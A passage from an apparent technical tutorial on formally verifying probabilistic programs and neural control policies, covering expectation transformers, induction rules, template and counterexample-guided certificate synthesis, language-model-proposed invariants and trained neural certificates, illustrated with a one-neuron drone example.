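Applying Φ repeatedly to the zero function approaches the least fixed point from below. For the one-neuron policy, let the loop run while 1 < x < 20 and let f = [x ≥ 20]. Then n + 1 applications of Φ give the probability of failure within n steps. From x = 10, the first ten results are 0, the eleventh is 1/1024, the fifteenth is about 0.0016, and the limit is 0.00225. Each result is a correct lower bound, but we can't tell from the sequence how far it is from the limit. The sequence is more useful for refuting a proposed upper bound, because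 if the bound is too low, the results will eventually exceed it.

### Upper bounds by induction

To prove an upper bound, the certifier guesses a function I and computes Φ(I) by working backwards from I through one iteration of the loop. By Park induction, if Φ(I) ≤ I at every state, then wp[loop](f) ≤ I. When f is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 in the target, this is the nonnegative safety rule of the previous section.

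Writing the rule with Φ makes it easy to see that we can set I to 0 in the target, because the loop stops there and f is 0. The earlier RASM, exp(0.25(x − 10)), was positive in the target, which made its bound looser than necessary. We can instead set I to 0 for x ≤ 1, to 1 for x ≥ 20, and to exp(c(x − 20)) in between. Then c can be 0.46 on the real line, and the proved bound on the failure probability from x = 10 drops from 0.082 to e^(−4.6), about 0.010.

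A steeper exponential again fails just above x = 1. An unlucky draw there moves the drone to about 2.5, but the next step has an even chance of landing it. Basgöze, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*, use a stronger rule, k-induction, that can take such later steps into account. For k = 2 it requires only

Φ(min(Φ(I), I)) ≤ I.

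This allows c = 0.55, which lowers the bound to e^(−5.5), about 0.0041. The extra step makes the formulas longer, which matters a great deal once the loop contains a network.

### Expected running time

Kaminski, Katoen and colleagues (2016), in *Weakest Precondition Reasoning for Expected Run-Times of Probabilistic Programs*, adapted the calculus to time. Their expected-runtime transformer ert[C](t) gives the expected time to run C and then wait for a further time t. Its rules are those for wp with one unit added for each assignment and each test of a condition. They note that one can count only loop iterations instead, and for the one-neuron loop this gives

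Φ(I) = [x > 1]·(1 + wp[body](I)).

Again, Φ(I) ≤ I proves that I is an upper bound. Let us check I(x) = 2x + 3, which is nonnegative wherever the loop can go from a state above 1. For x > 1 the condition is

1 + 2(x − π(x)) + 3 ≤ 2x + 3,

which simplifies to π(x) ≥ ½. This holds for every x > 1, as the earlier RSM already required, and from x = 10 it gives the same bound of 23 steps. Under the original cost model, each iteration costs four units and the final test costs one. The corresponding bound is 8x + 13, or 93 units from x = 10.

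Outside the target, Φ(I) ≤ I means that E[I(s')] ≤ I(s) − 1, which is the definition of an RSM with ε = 1. Dividing any other RSM by its ε gives one of this form. Here, 2x + 3 is the earlier certificate x + 1.5 divided by its ε of 0.5. The transformer version is slightly more general because I may be infinite. The certifier can therefore encode a supporting invariant in I itself, for example by setting I(x) = x + 1 on the integers from −1 upwards and ∞ everywhere else. The inequality holds trivially where I is infinite, so I(10) = 11 gives the earlier bound of 11 steps from x = 10.

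### Why lower bounds are harder

The reverse condition, I ≤ Φ(I), does not prove that I is a lower bound. For the hovering drone with f = 1, the function I = 1 satisfies this condition, but the probability that the loop ends is 0.

The reverse rule can fail even for loops that end quickly. Hark and colleagues give an example that flips a fair coin in each round. Heads ends the loop and tails adds 1 to b, while a counter k goes up by 1 in every round. The expected final value of b is its current value plus 1. But b + 1 + 2ᵏ also satisfies the equation, because 2ᵏ doubles in each round while half of the runs stop. Starting from b = 0 and k = 10, the rule would give a lower bound of 1,025 for an expected value that is actually 1.

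The extra term's average stays above zero only because its value grows on fewer and fewer runs, and the term vanishes in the limit. By Fatou's lemma, a standard theorem of probability, a nonnegative quantity can lose expected value in the limit in this way but cannot gain any. An upper bound still holds after such a loss, though it may be looser, while a lower bound may become false.

Hark and colleagues proved that a finite I with I ≤ Φ(I) is a lower bound if the loop body ends with probability 1 and one of these conditions holds:

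- from each starting state, the number of iterations has a fixed limit, and I stays finite under repeated application of Φ;
- the expected number of iterations is finite, I changes by at most a fixed amount on average in each iteration, I equals f where the loop stops, and Φ(I) is finite;
- f and I are both bounded, and the loop ends with probability 1.

The coin-flipping example fails the second condition because 2ᵏ changes by larger and larger amounts.

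For the one-neuron policy on the integers, I(x) = 1 − 1.839^(x − 20) is a bounded candidate for the probability of landing safely, and it satisfies I ≤ Φ(I). Since the RSM has already shown that the loop ends with probability 1, I is a lower bound on that probability, and a run from x = 10 succeeds with probability at least 0.9977. This argument would be invalid without the termination proof, so a certifier who receives a lower bound on a success probability should look for a separate termination argument.

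The version of their rule for running time works the same way. Let I(x) = x − 1 while the loop runs and 0 after it stops. On average I changes by at most 2 in each step, and I ≤ Φ(I), so the expected time from x = 10 is at least 9 steps. The true value is 9.79, and the upper bound is 11. Hark and colleagues applied the rule to a much harder program, which collects N kinds of coupons at random, and proved a lower bound of N(1 + ½ + … + 1/N) on its expected running time.

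### The same equations as in reinforcement learning

Anyone who has trained a policy has met these equations already. For a fixed policy π, a reward r(s) in each state and no discounting of the future, the Bellman equation is

v(s) = r(s) + E[v(s') | s, π(s)].

If the reward is 1 in every state outside the target and 0 once the run reaches it, v is the expected number of steps to the target, and the right-hand side is the Φ for time. If the only reward is 1 on entering an unsafe state, after which the run stops, v is the failure probability. If someone else chooses among several actions, a minimum or maximum goes before the expected value, as in the rule for an opponent's choice.

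In *J-P*, Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) proved that minimal and maximal expected rewards are the least solutions of the Bellman equations for MDPs with countably many states and nonnegative rewards. Earlier versions of the theorem excluded infinite expected rewards, which programs easily produce. For example, the fair random walk has an infinite expected running time. The theorem has to specify the least solution because the function that is infinite everywhere always solves the equations.

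Reinforcement learning algorithms look for a v that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation on sampled states. A certificate must satisfy only an inequality, but at every state, so a learned value function is at best a candidate certificate. An error of 0.01 in the wrong direction at one state is enough to break the induction.

### What relative completeness promises

A tool can work only with functions that it can represent. In their 2020 paper, Batz and colleagues built a language of formulas from arithmetic, conditions, and suprema and infima over variables. They proved that if f is in the language, so is wp[C](f), for every program C in their programming language. One can therefore check a claimed bound g on wp[C](f) by constructing a formula for wp[C](f) and comparing it with g, which moves all the difficulty of handling loops into proving a single inequality between two formulas.

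The arithmetic can express ReLU because it includes truncated subtraction, a ∸ b, which returns a − b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the same as ReLU(a − b). The one-neuron policy, for example, is x/2 ∸ (x/2 ∸ 1). So the theorem covers a loop around a ReLU network with rational weights, provided that the noise is discrete and the dynamics use only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

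The result is only "relative" because someone must still decide whether the final inequality holds, and no algorithm can do so in every case. The formula for a loop is also unlikely to be usable in practice, because it encodes whole runs of the program as single numbers. The theorem does not cover Gaussian noise. For someone certifying a policy, it is probably most useful as assurance that a proof never fails because the language cannot express the necessary bound.

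### What deductive tools do

Caesar is an open-source verifier built on these rules. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, describe five years of work on it. The user has to supply

- the program, with any randomness written out;
- the quantity to measure at the end, and the claimed bound on its expected value;
- whether the bound is an upper or a lower one;
- for each loop, a proof rule and whatever it needs, usually a function I.

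Caesar pushes the quantity backwards through the code, turns the claim into a logical formula and passes that formula to Z3, a solver that searches for variable values that would make the claim false. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". A counterexample may show only that the user's I fails the induction test, even though the bound is true. Caesar warns about unsound combinations, such as using ordinary Park induction to prove a lower bound.

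One of its examples is a protocol that sends a file over a noisy channel, where each attempt at sending a packet fails with probability 0.01. The claim is that the transfer fails with probability at most

1 − (1 − 0.01^m)^n

for n packets with m attempts each. The formula leaves m and n as variables, so a single proof covers files of any length, which no amount of simulation could do.

These programs are small. In the benchmarks of *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023), which introduced Caesar, verification took 0.2 seconds on average and 2.3 seconds at most. The later case studies include mutual exclusion, a consensus protocol, random walks and a sum of uniform random numbers, but no neural network. If the program and the bounds are linear, checking a given I is decidable, so in principle the solver always reaches an answer. Schröer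 and colleagues expect difficulties with machine-learning software because it samples heavily from continuous distributions. Caesar can approximate these by finite sums, though this adds terms.

The size of the formulas has been a bottleneck even without a network. Basgöze and colleagues give the example of a loop that inspects N array entries and flips a coin for each positive one. Writing out the expected result as a list takes 2ᴺ cases. Their tool, DDSolve, stores the cases as a diagram in which branches can share their continuations. Only the number of positive entries matters in this example, so the diagram grows with N². DDSolve also removes impossible branches, which reduced the diagram for one program from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

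They used these methods to verify a distributed protocol with 25 participants and array programs with hundreds of entries, up from 5 in both cases. Caesar remains faster on many small programs. DDSolve can handle nonlinear quantities, but removing impossible branches then often takes too long.

### Pushing a ReLU layer through the rules

Now replace the policy with a layer of two neurons:

```
h1 := ReLU(x/2 + 1)
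h2 := ReLU(x/2 - 1)
a  := h1 - h2 - 1
```

This keeps the action between −1 and 1, and for x ≥ −2 it matches the one-neuron policy. Each ReLU is an if-statement, so there are four cases. For f = x, the rules give:

| First neuron | Second neuron | States | Expected next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x > 2 | x − 1 |
| on | off | −2 < x ≤ 2 | x/2 |
| off | off | x ≤ −2 | x + 1 |
| off | on | none | 3x/2 |

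A solver can discard the last row as contradictory, and the loop condition x > 1 rules out the third row. Proving the bound 2x + 3 then only requires checking the two remaining cases, which are both easy.

The number of cases grows quickly when the proof covers more than one step. A second step evaluates the network again for each of the two noise outcomes, so the rules produce up to 4³ = 64 cases, and a third step brings this to 4⁷ = 16,384. Most of these cases are impossible. Without the loop condition, the 64 cases for two steps reduce to six intervals of x. But the solver has to rule out the impossible cases, and states with more dimensions generally allow many more combinations. The sharing that helped with the array program is unlikely to help here, because trained neurons have different weights and each combination usually leads to a different formula.

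Applying the calculus to a whole trained network looks feasible for a handful of neurons but infeasible for hundreds, unless another method first simplifies the network. Nonlinear dynamics or activation functions such as tanh make even a single case hard for the solver.

### Proving the code around the network

The calculus is more useful for the ordinary code around a policy, such as a guard that overrides dangerous actions or a scheduler that controls when to retry or switch to a backup. When verifying this code, the certifier can replace the network with an adversary that can choose any action within stated limits. The proof then covers every network whose actions stay within those limits.

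In the running example, let I be 2x + 3 while the loop runs and 0 once it has stopped. The inequality for expected time then holds for any action of at least ½. A guard can enforce this in one line:

```
if a < 1/2: a := 1/2
```

With this guard in place, the expected number of steps from x = 10 is at most 23 whatever the network outputs, so the developer can retrain the network without redoing the proof. Without the guard, a network verifier has to show that the output is at least ½ whenever x > 1. Tools already exist for this kind of check on single decisions.

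However, a limit this weak makes the bound on risk much looser. If all we know is that the action is at least ½, the exponential certificate works only up to c = 0.26, and the proved upper bound on the failure probability from x = 10 is 0.074, about 33 times the true value for the one-neuron policy. Also requiring the action to be at least 1 whenever x ≥ 2 brings the bound back to 0.010. The certifier therefore has to find both the function I and limits on the action that are strong enough for the loop proof and simple enough to check on the network.

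## Solving for a certificate of fixed shape

All the functions I and V so far came from someone who knew where to look. Template synthesis gives the search to a computer. A template is a formula of fixed shape with unknown coefficients, such as V(x) = αx + β, and the method has four steps:

1. choose the template;
2. write each certificate condition as a statement about all states in the supporting invariant;
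3. replace each statement with equations and inequalities that contain only the coefficients and some auxiliary numbers;
4. let an optimisation solver find values for them.

The third step needs a theorem, because there are infinitely many states and a solver can't substitute them one by one.

### Linear templates

For linear conditions the theorem is Farkas' lemma. Let g₁, …, gₘ be linear functions, possibly with constant terms, and suppose that at least one state makes all of them nonnegative. Then another such function g is nonnegative wherever g₁, …, gₘ are all nonnegative if and only if

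g = λ₀ + λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ

for some numbers λ₀, …, λₘ ≥ 0. If these multipliers exist, g is obviously nonnegative there. The useful half of the lemma is the converse, which guarantees that a search for multipliers misses nothing.

In the one-neuron example, we look for a ranking supermartingale V(x) = αx + β with ε = 1. The neuron divides the loop states into two activation regions, sets on which every neuron stays on or stays off. For 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 it is off and the action is x/2, and for x ≥ 2 it is on and the action is 1. Since the noise averages out, V falls by α·π(x) on average. The supporting invariant is x ≥ −1.5. This gives three conditions:

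| Condition | States | Must be nonnegative | Form required by Farkas' lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| V falls by 1 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | αx/2 − 1 | λ₀ + λ₁(x − 1) + λ₂(2 − x) |
| V falls by 1 | x ≥ 2 | α − 1 | μ₀ + μ₁(x − 2) |
| V ≥ 0 | x ≥ −1.5 | αx + β | ν₀ + ν₁(x + 1.5) |

The last two columns must agree for every x, so both their coefficients of x and their constants must match. In the first row this means α/2 = λ₁ − λ₂ and −1 = λ₀ − λ₁ + 2λ₂, so λ₀ = α/2 − 1 − λ₂. Since neither λ₀ nor λ₂ can be negative, α must be at least 2. The second row requires only α ≥ 1, and the third requires β ≥ 1.5α. Minimising V(10) = 10α + β under these constraints gives α = 2 and β = 3, so V(x) = 2x + 3, which gives the same bound of 23 steps as before.

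The problem has nine unknowns and six equations, all linear. Solvers handle linear programs in polynomial time, and the multipliers they return are a proof that anyone can check. For a lexicographic certificate, a solver can find the functions one at a time. The first linear program looks for a function that falls on as many of the program's transitions as possible and rises on none of the others. The next linear program does the same for the transitions that remain. If at some step no function falls on any remaining transition, no list of linear functions exists for that invariant.

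But the certifier had to supply the invariant. If its boundary −1.5 were an unknown c, the third row would contain the product ν₁·c, and the problem would no longer be linear. The same happens if the policy also has unknown coefficients. Ren and Zhao (2026) point out in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* that the matrix version of such bilinear problems is NP-hard.

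### Polynomial templates

Linear functions are often too weak to serve as certificates. *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* (Chatterjee, Fu and Goharshady, 2016) gives the example of a gambler who plays while the stake is between 1 and 10. In each round an opponent chooses either a fair bet or one that the gambler loses with probability 0.51. A linear V doesn't fall on average under the fair bet, so no linear certificate exists. A quadratic one proves that the program takes at most 5(x₀ − 1)(10 − x₀) + 51 steps on average from a stake of x₀, or 151 steps from x₀ = 5.

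A quadratic also helps with risk in the one-neuron example, where the best linear certificate gave a bound of 0.52 on the failure probability from x = 10. Let V(x) = (x + ½)²/20.5² on the integers from −1 upwards. After multiplication by 20.5², the conditions of the nonnegative safety rule hold for these reasons:

- V is never negative, because (x + ½)² is a square;
- V ≥ 1 for x ≥ 20, because (x + ½)² − 20.5² = (x − 20)² + 41(x − 20);
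- V does not rise on average for x ≥ 2, because its expected decrease is 2(x − 2).

The bound is (10.5/20.5)², about 0.26. Raising the degree to four gives a much lower bound, 0.030, using (3x⁴ − 46x³ + 213x² + 58x)/198,360, which meets the conditions on the same integers. The true value is 0.00225, so even this quartic is much worse than the exponential certificates, which no polynomial template contains.

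Each reason in the list writes a polynomial as squares plus nonnegative multiples of the functions that define the region. A family of theorems called Positivstellensätze says when this is possible. In Putinar's version, if g is strictly positive wherever g₁, …, gₘ ≥ 0, and one of these inequalities alone already describes a bounded set, then

g = h₀ + h₁g₁ + … + hₘgₘ,

where each h is a sum of squares of polynomials. These sums of squares play the part of Farkas' multipliers. A solver can search for them because a polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it equals yᵀQy, where y lists all monomials up to degree d and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix, one for which yᵀQy is never negative. The result is a semidefinite program, which resembles a linear program but has matrices among its unknowns.

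Schmüdgen's version requires only that the whole region be bounded, but it uses a sum of squares for each of the 2ᵐ products of the gᵢ. Handelman's theorem applies to bounded regions with linear boundaries. It weights products of the gᵢ by nonnegative numbers, so the problem is again one of linear programming. In all three cases, the certifier must limit the degree of the multipliers or the length of the products. For some simple loops over bounded regions, Chatterjee and colleagues show that raising these limits eventually finds a polynomial certificate if one exists.

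They solved six small programs this way, four by linear programming in at most 0.02 seconds each and two by semidefinite programming in 0.12 and 0.72 seconds. Harder questions take longer, such as bounding the chance that a program overruns a deadline. Kura, Urabe and Hasuo (2018), in *Tail Probabilities for Randomized Program Runtimes via Martingales for Higher Moments*, bound this chance using certificates for the average of the squared or cubed running time. Linear templates took less than 0.2 seconds. Polynomial templates took 25 to 362 seconds, but they bounded the average squared running time of three programs on which linear templates failed.

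The semidefinite solver was also unreliable. It reported "infeasible" for a certificate that Kura and colleagues could verify by hand. It also did so for a program whose expected time the linear template had bounded, even though every linear function also fits a quadratic template. They attribute these failures to rounding errors, which seem to get worse when the numbers are large. Rounding can also lead a tool to accept a bad certificate. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) rechecked seven certificates that a tool using sums of squares had accepted for systems without randomness, and four failed the exact conditions. So the certifier should treat a semidefinite solver's output as a candidate and check it in exact arithmetic.

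### How the problem grows

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The matrix Q has one row for each monomial of degree at most d/2.

| State variables | Degree | Coefficients | Rows in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 15 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,001 | 66 |
| 20 | 6 | 230,230 | 1,771 |

The largest Q here has about 1.57 million independent entries, and each condition needs several such matrices, though the multipliers can have lower degree. A ten-dimensional box has 20 boundary inequalities, so Putinar's form uses 21 sums of squares, while Schmüdgen's uses 2²⁰, about a million.

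A ReLU policy multiplies the number of conditions. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary, and k flat boundaries divide an n-dimensional space into at most C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, n) regions. For one layer of 128 neurons and a state of four numbers, the maximum is 11,017,633 regions, far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ conceivable on-off patterns. Every region needs its own copy of the decrease condition, with a multiplier for each neuron's boundary, so the linear program can have 1.4 billion multipliers even though a linear V in four variables has only five coefficients. Many boundaries are redundant in any one region, and trained networks may have far fewer regions than the maximum. Further layers subdivide the regions again.

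The method does not apply directly to policies that use tanh or the sigmoid function. Both are built from exponentials, so no finite set of polynomial pieces reproduces them exactly. Substituting such a policy into the decrease condition does not give a polynomial inequality, so neither Farkas' lemma nor a Positivstellensatz applies. The certifier can instead bound tanh above and below by piecewise-linear functions and prove the condition for every action between the bounds. This is sound, but if the bounds are too loose, they may include actions for which the condition fails, and tightening them requires more pieces.

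In their 2026 paper on value functions, Abate and colleagues identify poor scaling to large or continuous state spaces as a key challenge for all synthesis by constrained optimisation. Using a neural network as the template avoids the growth in the number of coefficients, but the theorems that remove the quantifier no longer apply.

### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis avoids writing down the condition for every region in advance. One component proposes coefficients that satisfy the conditions at a finite list of states. A second, the verifier, looks for a state where the resulting certificate fails. If it finds one, it adds that state to the list, and the first component proposes new coefficients.

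In the one-neuron example, suppose the first candidate is V = 0. The verifier returns x = 10, where V should fall by 1 and does not, so α must be at least 1. The next candidate, V = x, fails at x = 1, where the action is only ½, so α ≥ 2. Then V = 2x fails at x = −1.5, where it is negative, so β ≥ 1.5α. The fourth candidate, 2x + 3, passes. Each counterexample gave one linear inequality for α and β and required at most one evaluation of the network, however many regions the network has. The verifier still has to search every region, so verification is now the hard part.

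Batz, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants*, built such a loop for programs with integer variables and coin flips, using piecewise linear templates. In one example, a program sends 8 million packets. Each attempt fails with probability 0.001, and ten failures in a row abort the transfer. A model checker that lists every state would need to list about 80 million. The first template bounds the probability of failure by α·sent + β·fail + γ while the transfer runs, 1 after an abort and 0 after success. Setting all coefficients to 0 gives a bound of 0 during the transfer, and the verifier returns a state where this is too low. In that state, 7,999,999 packets have been sent and the last nine attempts have failed, so the risk is 0.001. After six such counterexamples, the tool proves that the transfer fails with probability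 at most 0.9.

This bound is very loose, since the true probability is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The risk grows roughly a thousandfold with each consecutive failure, and a linear function can't match that growth. The same template cannot even prove a bound of 0.8. When no coefficients fit the counterexamples collected so far, the template provably contains no certificate, so the tool splits the state space into more pieces. With more pieces, it proved a bound of 0.05 for a family of such protocols. Letting the solver choose where to split was too slow, so a separate outer loop chooses the pieces.

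On programs with finitely many states, the tool often beat the model checker Storm, which ran out of memory or time on everything except two small grid programs. One network protocol with 10¹⁶ states took 2 to 20 seconds, depending on how tight the bound was. For another program, three increasingly tight bounds took 1, 24 and 4,933 seconds. But on a program that merely increments one of two counters at random until one reaches 1,000, the tool found nothing in two hours, while Storm needed 11 seconds. The large state spaces come from two to four integer variables with large ranges, so these results are little evidence of how the tool would perform on a policy with twenty inputs.

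The user has to state the bound that the tool should prove. *Piecewise Analysis of Probabilistic Programs via k-Induction* (2024) removes this requirement with a method that computes piecewise-linear bounds directly, but the method has to solve a bilinear problem.

| Tool | Certificate | Test programs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan | linear | 11, with 2 to 10 variables | under 0.1 s |
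| Chatterjee and colleagues | degree 1 or 2 | 6 | under 0.8 s |
| Kura and colleagues | linear | 7 | under 0.2 s |
| Kura and colleagues | degree 2 or 3 | 5 | 25 to 362 s |
| Batz and colleagues, expected time | piecewise linear | 25 | 0.05 to 14 s |
| Batz and colleagues, finite-state risk | piecewise linear | up to 10¹⁶ states | under 1 s to 82 min, if successful |

None of these test programs contains a neural network.

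### Certificates proposed by language models

A language model can propose certificates without a template. Its mistakes do not threaten soundness as long as a separate checker verifies every condition. This already works well for programs without randomness. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 866 verification tasks, checking directly whether each proposed loop invariant helps to prove the claim. The tool in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) solved 445 of 460 tasks on C programs.

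For control systems, *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the shape of a barrier certificate and an SMT solver, such as Z3, to check it. Ren and Zhao fine-tuned a model to write the whole formula, and found that it succeeded more often and faster than existing numerical and neural methods. Cao and colleagues added Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step of a proof. Their language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a policy. The tool first tests the candidate on sampled states, then sends most conditions to SMT solvers for up to 30 seconds each. A second agent uses Lean to try to prove the remaining conditions and any that the solvers leave unresolved. Failed states and error messages go back to the proposer, which gets at most five attempts.

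This verified 81 of 105 systems, against 63 when the model had a single attempt and no feedback. For tanh policies, the comparison of checkers is more relevant than these totals. SMT solvers alone proved all 41 successful certificates for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 for systems with terms such as cosines. Lean alone proved 34 of those 40, and the combination proved them all. In one example, the SMT solvers proved three conditions but not the fourth, which contained a cosine on an unbounded region. The agent proved the fourth in Lean on the third attempt.

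All these systems are deterministic, and their policies are short formulas. There seems to be no published work yet on using language models to propose invariants for probabilistic programs, and Schröer and colleagues list it as future work for their verifier Caesar. There is no obvious obstacle, since an expected value over a few coin flips is only a weighted sum of ordinary terms. A language model might well suggest an exponential for the one-neuron example, where polynomial templates do badly. A large trained policy is harder, because its weights give the language model few clues and the checker still has to handle every neuron.

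### Replacing the network with something simpler

Another way to avoid the network's neurons is to fit a simpler policy to the network's behaviour, which is called distillation, and certify that policy instead. A short program with ten linear branches needs ten copies of the decrease condition, where the network might need millions. A decision tree can need far more than ten, because it usually assigns one constant action to each box of states. If the action is the average of four inputs between 0 and 1, matching it to within 0.01 with boxes of equal size takes 6.25 million boxes, each 0.02 wide. A polynomial policy has no regions, but its degree multiplies the degree of the certificate. With linear dynamics, a degree-4 certificate and a degree-3 policy give a condition of degree 12, which in four variables has 1,820 coefficients, compared with 70 for degree 4.

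The certificate then holds for the copy, which may differ from the network. Suppose someone distils the one-neuron policy into the rule "always take action 1". On the integers, the copy matches the network in every loop state, so any proof about runs from 10 holds for both. On the real line, V(x) = x + 2 proves that the copy lands within 12 steps on average from x = 10. The proof fails for the network because at x = 1.5 the action is 0.75, so V falls by only 0.75.

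To transfer the result, the certifier must bound the difference between the two policies at every state and find a certificate that holds for any difference within that bound. Here the difference is at most ½, so we can treat the action as any number between ½ and 3/2. V(x) = 2x + 5 then proves a bound of 25 steps, slightly worse than the 23 steps that Farkas' lemma gave for the network directly. Bounding the difference still requires verifying the network, but only for one decision at a time, and agreement on 99.9% of sampled states does not establish the bound.

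The alternative is to deploy the copy and accept whatever performance it loses. The loss depends on the task and on how closely the copy fits, and it can be measured by simulation. In the example, the copy "always take action 1" loses nothing from x = 10. The rule "always take action ½" is just as easy to certify, but it takes between 18 and 22 steps on average if the unsafe set is ignored, about twice the network's 9.79. Performance is also a question for the policies in Cao and colleagues' experiments, because the language model generates them to make a proof possible and nobody trains them for reward.

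A developer who knows the dynamics can also keep both policies. At each step, the controller computes the expected next value of V under the network's action. If that value is at least ε below the current one and every possible next state is in the invariant, the controller uses the network's action. Otherwise, it uses the copy's. The combined policy therefore satisfies the certificate conditions at every state, without any proof about the network. The controller must be able to compute that expected value, or an upper bound on it, in real time, which is trivial for two noise values and harder for Gaussian noise in many dimensions. If the copy takes over often, most of the network's advantage is lost.

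## Training a network to be the certificate

A template search can succeed only if someone has chosen a suitable shape of formula, and polynomials fit the exponential risk in the one-neuron example badly. A neural network can take many shapes, and its size does not have to grow with the number of monomials. Since 2021, several groups have trained networks as certificates for systems with randomness. They use a learner-verifier loop. This is the counterexample-guided search of the previous section, except that the learner, the component that proposes V, trains it by gradient descent instead of calling a linear solver.

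### One penalty for each condition

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce a single number, the loss. For a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), Žikelić and colleagues build the loss from penalties that are positive only where a condition fails:

| Condition | Penalty |
|---|---|
| V ≤ 1 at starting states | largest value of max(V(s) − 1, 0) |
| V ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at unsafe states | largest value of max(1/(1 − ρ) − V(s), 0) |
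| V falls on average outside the target | average of max(mean V(s') − V(s) + m, 0) |

The mean in the last row is over N sampled next states, and m is a small margin that allows for the gaps between the training states. V is never negative because its output layer applies softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. The loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants, since the verifier can use a coarser grid when the networks' outputs change slowly with their inputs.

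Suppose the current candidate for the one-neuron policy is V(x) = (x + 2)/12 and ρ = 0.9, so unsafe states need a value of at least 10. V is 1 at the start and falls by at least 0.04 on average in every loop state, so the penalties for these two conditions are 0 if m is small enough. But V(20) is only 1.83, which gives a penalty of about 8.2. If training raised only V(20) to 10, the expected next value from x = 19 would be 5.75, far above V(19) = 1.75, and the decrease penalty would become large. Training has to spread the increase over many states, which leads to a curve that steepens towards the unsafe set, like the exponentials we found by hand.

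The loss guides training, but a loss of zero is not a proof because the loss covers only a finite list of states. A valid certificate can also have a positive loss because of sampling error. With 16 sampled next states from x = 10, the linear candidate above appears to rise about 1% of the time, although its true expected value falls. Žikelić and colleagues prove that this error disappears as N grows.

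The training loop keeps a separate buffer of states for each condition. Each buffer starts with points from a grid over the state space. When the verifier finds a violation, it adds the offending states to the buffer for that condition and uses a finer grid in the next round. The loop stops when the verifier proves every condition. If time runs out first, the loop returns "unknown".

### Learning to prove that programs halt

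*Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2021) was the first paper to apply machine learning to this problem for probabilistic programs. Its ranking supermartingale (RSM) is a network with one hidden layer that sums a few ReLUs or squares, so it cannot be negative. To collect data, the method runs the loop body several times from each visited state, records the results, and continues from one of them. Training needs only these runs, not the source code. The solver Z3 then checks the trained network against the code.

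One of their programs collects marbles until it has enough red ones and enough blue ones. Each draw gives a red marble with probability 0.01 and a blue one otherwise. If "red" and "blue" are the numbers still missing, their sum falls by 1 at each draw, but it has no lower limit, because "blue" can go far below zero while the collector waits for red marbles. The method found

V = ReLU(red + 11) + ReLU(blue + 11).

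Each term stops falling once it reaches zero. While the loop runs, at least one colour is still missing, so V falls by at least 0.01 on average.

For each of 30 small programs, at least eight of ten training runs succeeded. Twelve of the programs were new, and none of the three existing tools in the comparison could prove that they halt in finite expected time. For the other 18, a tool based on Farkas' lemma took at most 0.02 seconds per program, while training alone took 2 to 31 seconds.

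To get these results, the researchers supplied the formula for the expected value of V by hand, and sometimes an extra invariant. Gradient descent rarely produces a weight of exactly zero, so the verifier tried 80 to 120 rounded versions of the network in each round. A three-colour version of the marble program, in which six of nine weights had to be close to zero, took 70 seconds to train.

The learner can miss rare events, which is a more serious weakness for safety work. When the probability of a red marble fell below 2⁻⁷, about 0.8%, the success rate dropped because the sampled runs contained too few red draws. The verifier still rejects any bad certificate, so the search fails without producing a false proof. But rare events usually matter most when certifying a policy, so the learner may need to sample them deliberately.

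### Neural and linear certificates on the same programs

Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) give the most direct test of what a network adds in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, using a method they first presented in 2023. They use the nonnegative safety rule, which bounds the failure probability by the value of V at the start, so they add a third term to the loss to make this value small. They weight the three terms 10, 100,000 and 1, with the largest weight on the requirement that V does not rise.

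They tried two ways of computing the expected next value during training. One averages over sampled next states, and the other derives an exact formula from the source code. In both cases, Z3 checks the result for every state, and a binary search finds the smallest bound Z3 can prove.

The 17 test programs model robots near hazards and software on unreliable hardware. The networks are tiny, with either one hidden layer of one to four neurons or a layer of three neurons followed by a layer of one. The table shows the average bounds for five of the programs.

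| Program | Linear template | Network, sampled | Network, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| `faulty_marbles` | none found | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| `cliff_crossing` | 0.455 | 0.055 | 0.059 |
| `repulse100` | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| `faulty_concave` | 0.182 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| `faulty_walk` | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Over the whole set, the networks gave bounds for four programs where the linear template failed, and better bounds for six more. On the seven simplest programs, their bounds were slightly worse. For these programs, the network had a single neuron, which is hardly more flexible than a linear function, and gradient descent found a less precise optimum than linear programming did.

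Estimating the expected value by sampling worked nearly as well as using the exact formula. On one program, sampling was the only neural approach that worked, because the formula had jumps that gradient descent could not handle. This is encouraging for policies, where an exact formula is rarely available.

Using a network takes longer, however. The linear template took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, while training and checking a network took 6 to 120 seconds with the formula and 17 to 254 seconds with sampling.

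Even the better bounds can be very loose. In `repulse100`, a robot starts at x = 10 and moves up by 1 or down by 2 with equal probability until x is negative. The hazard is x > 100. On the integers, V(x) = 1.618^(x − 101) stays constant on average, which proves that the failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁹. The network's bound of 0.027 is better than the linear 0.099 but is still at least 17 orders of magnitude too high. Its three neurons give a curve with at most three bends, and the slope can at most double at each bend inside the loop.

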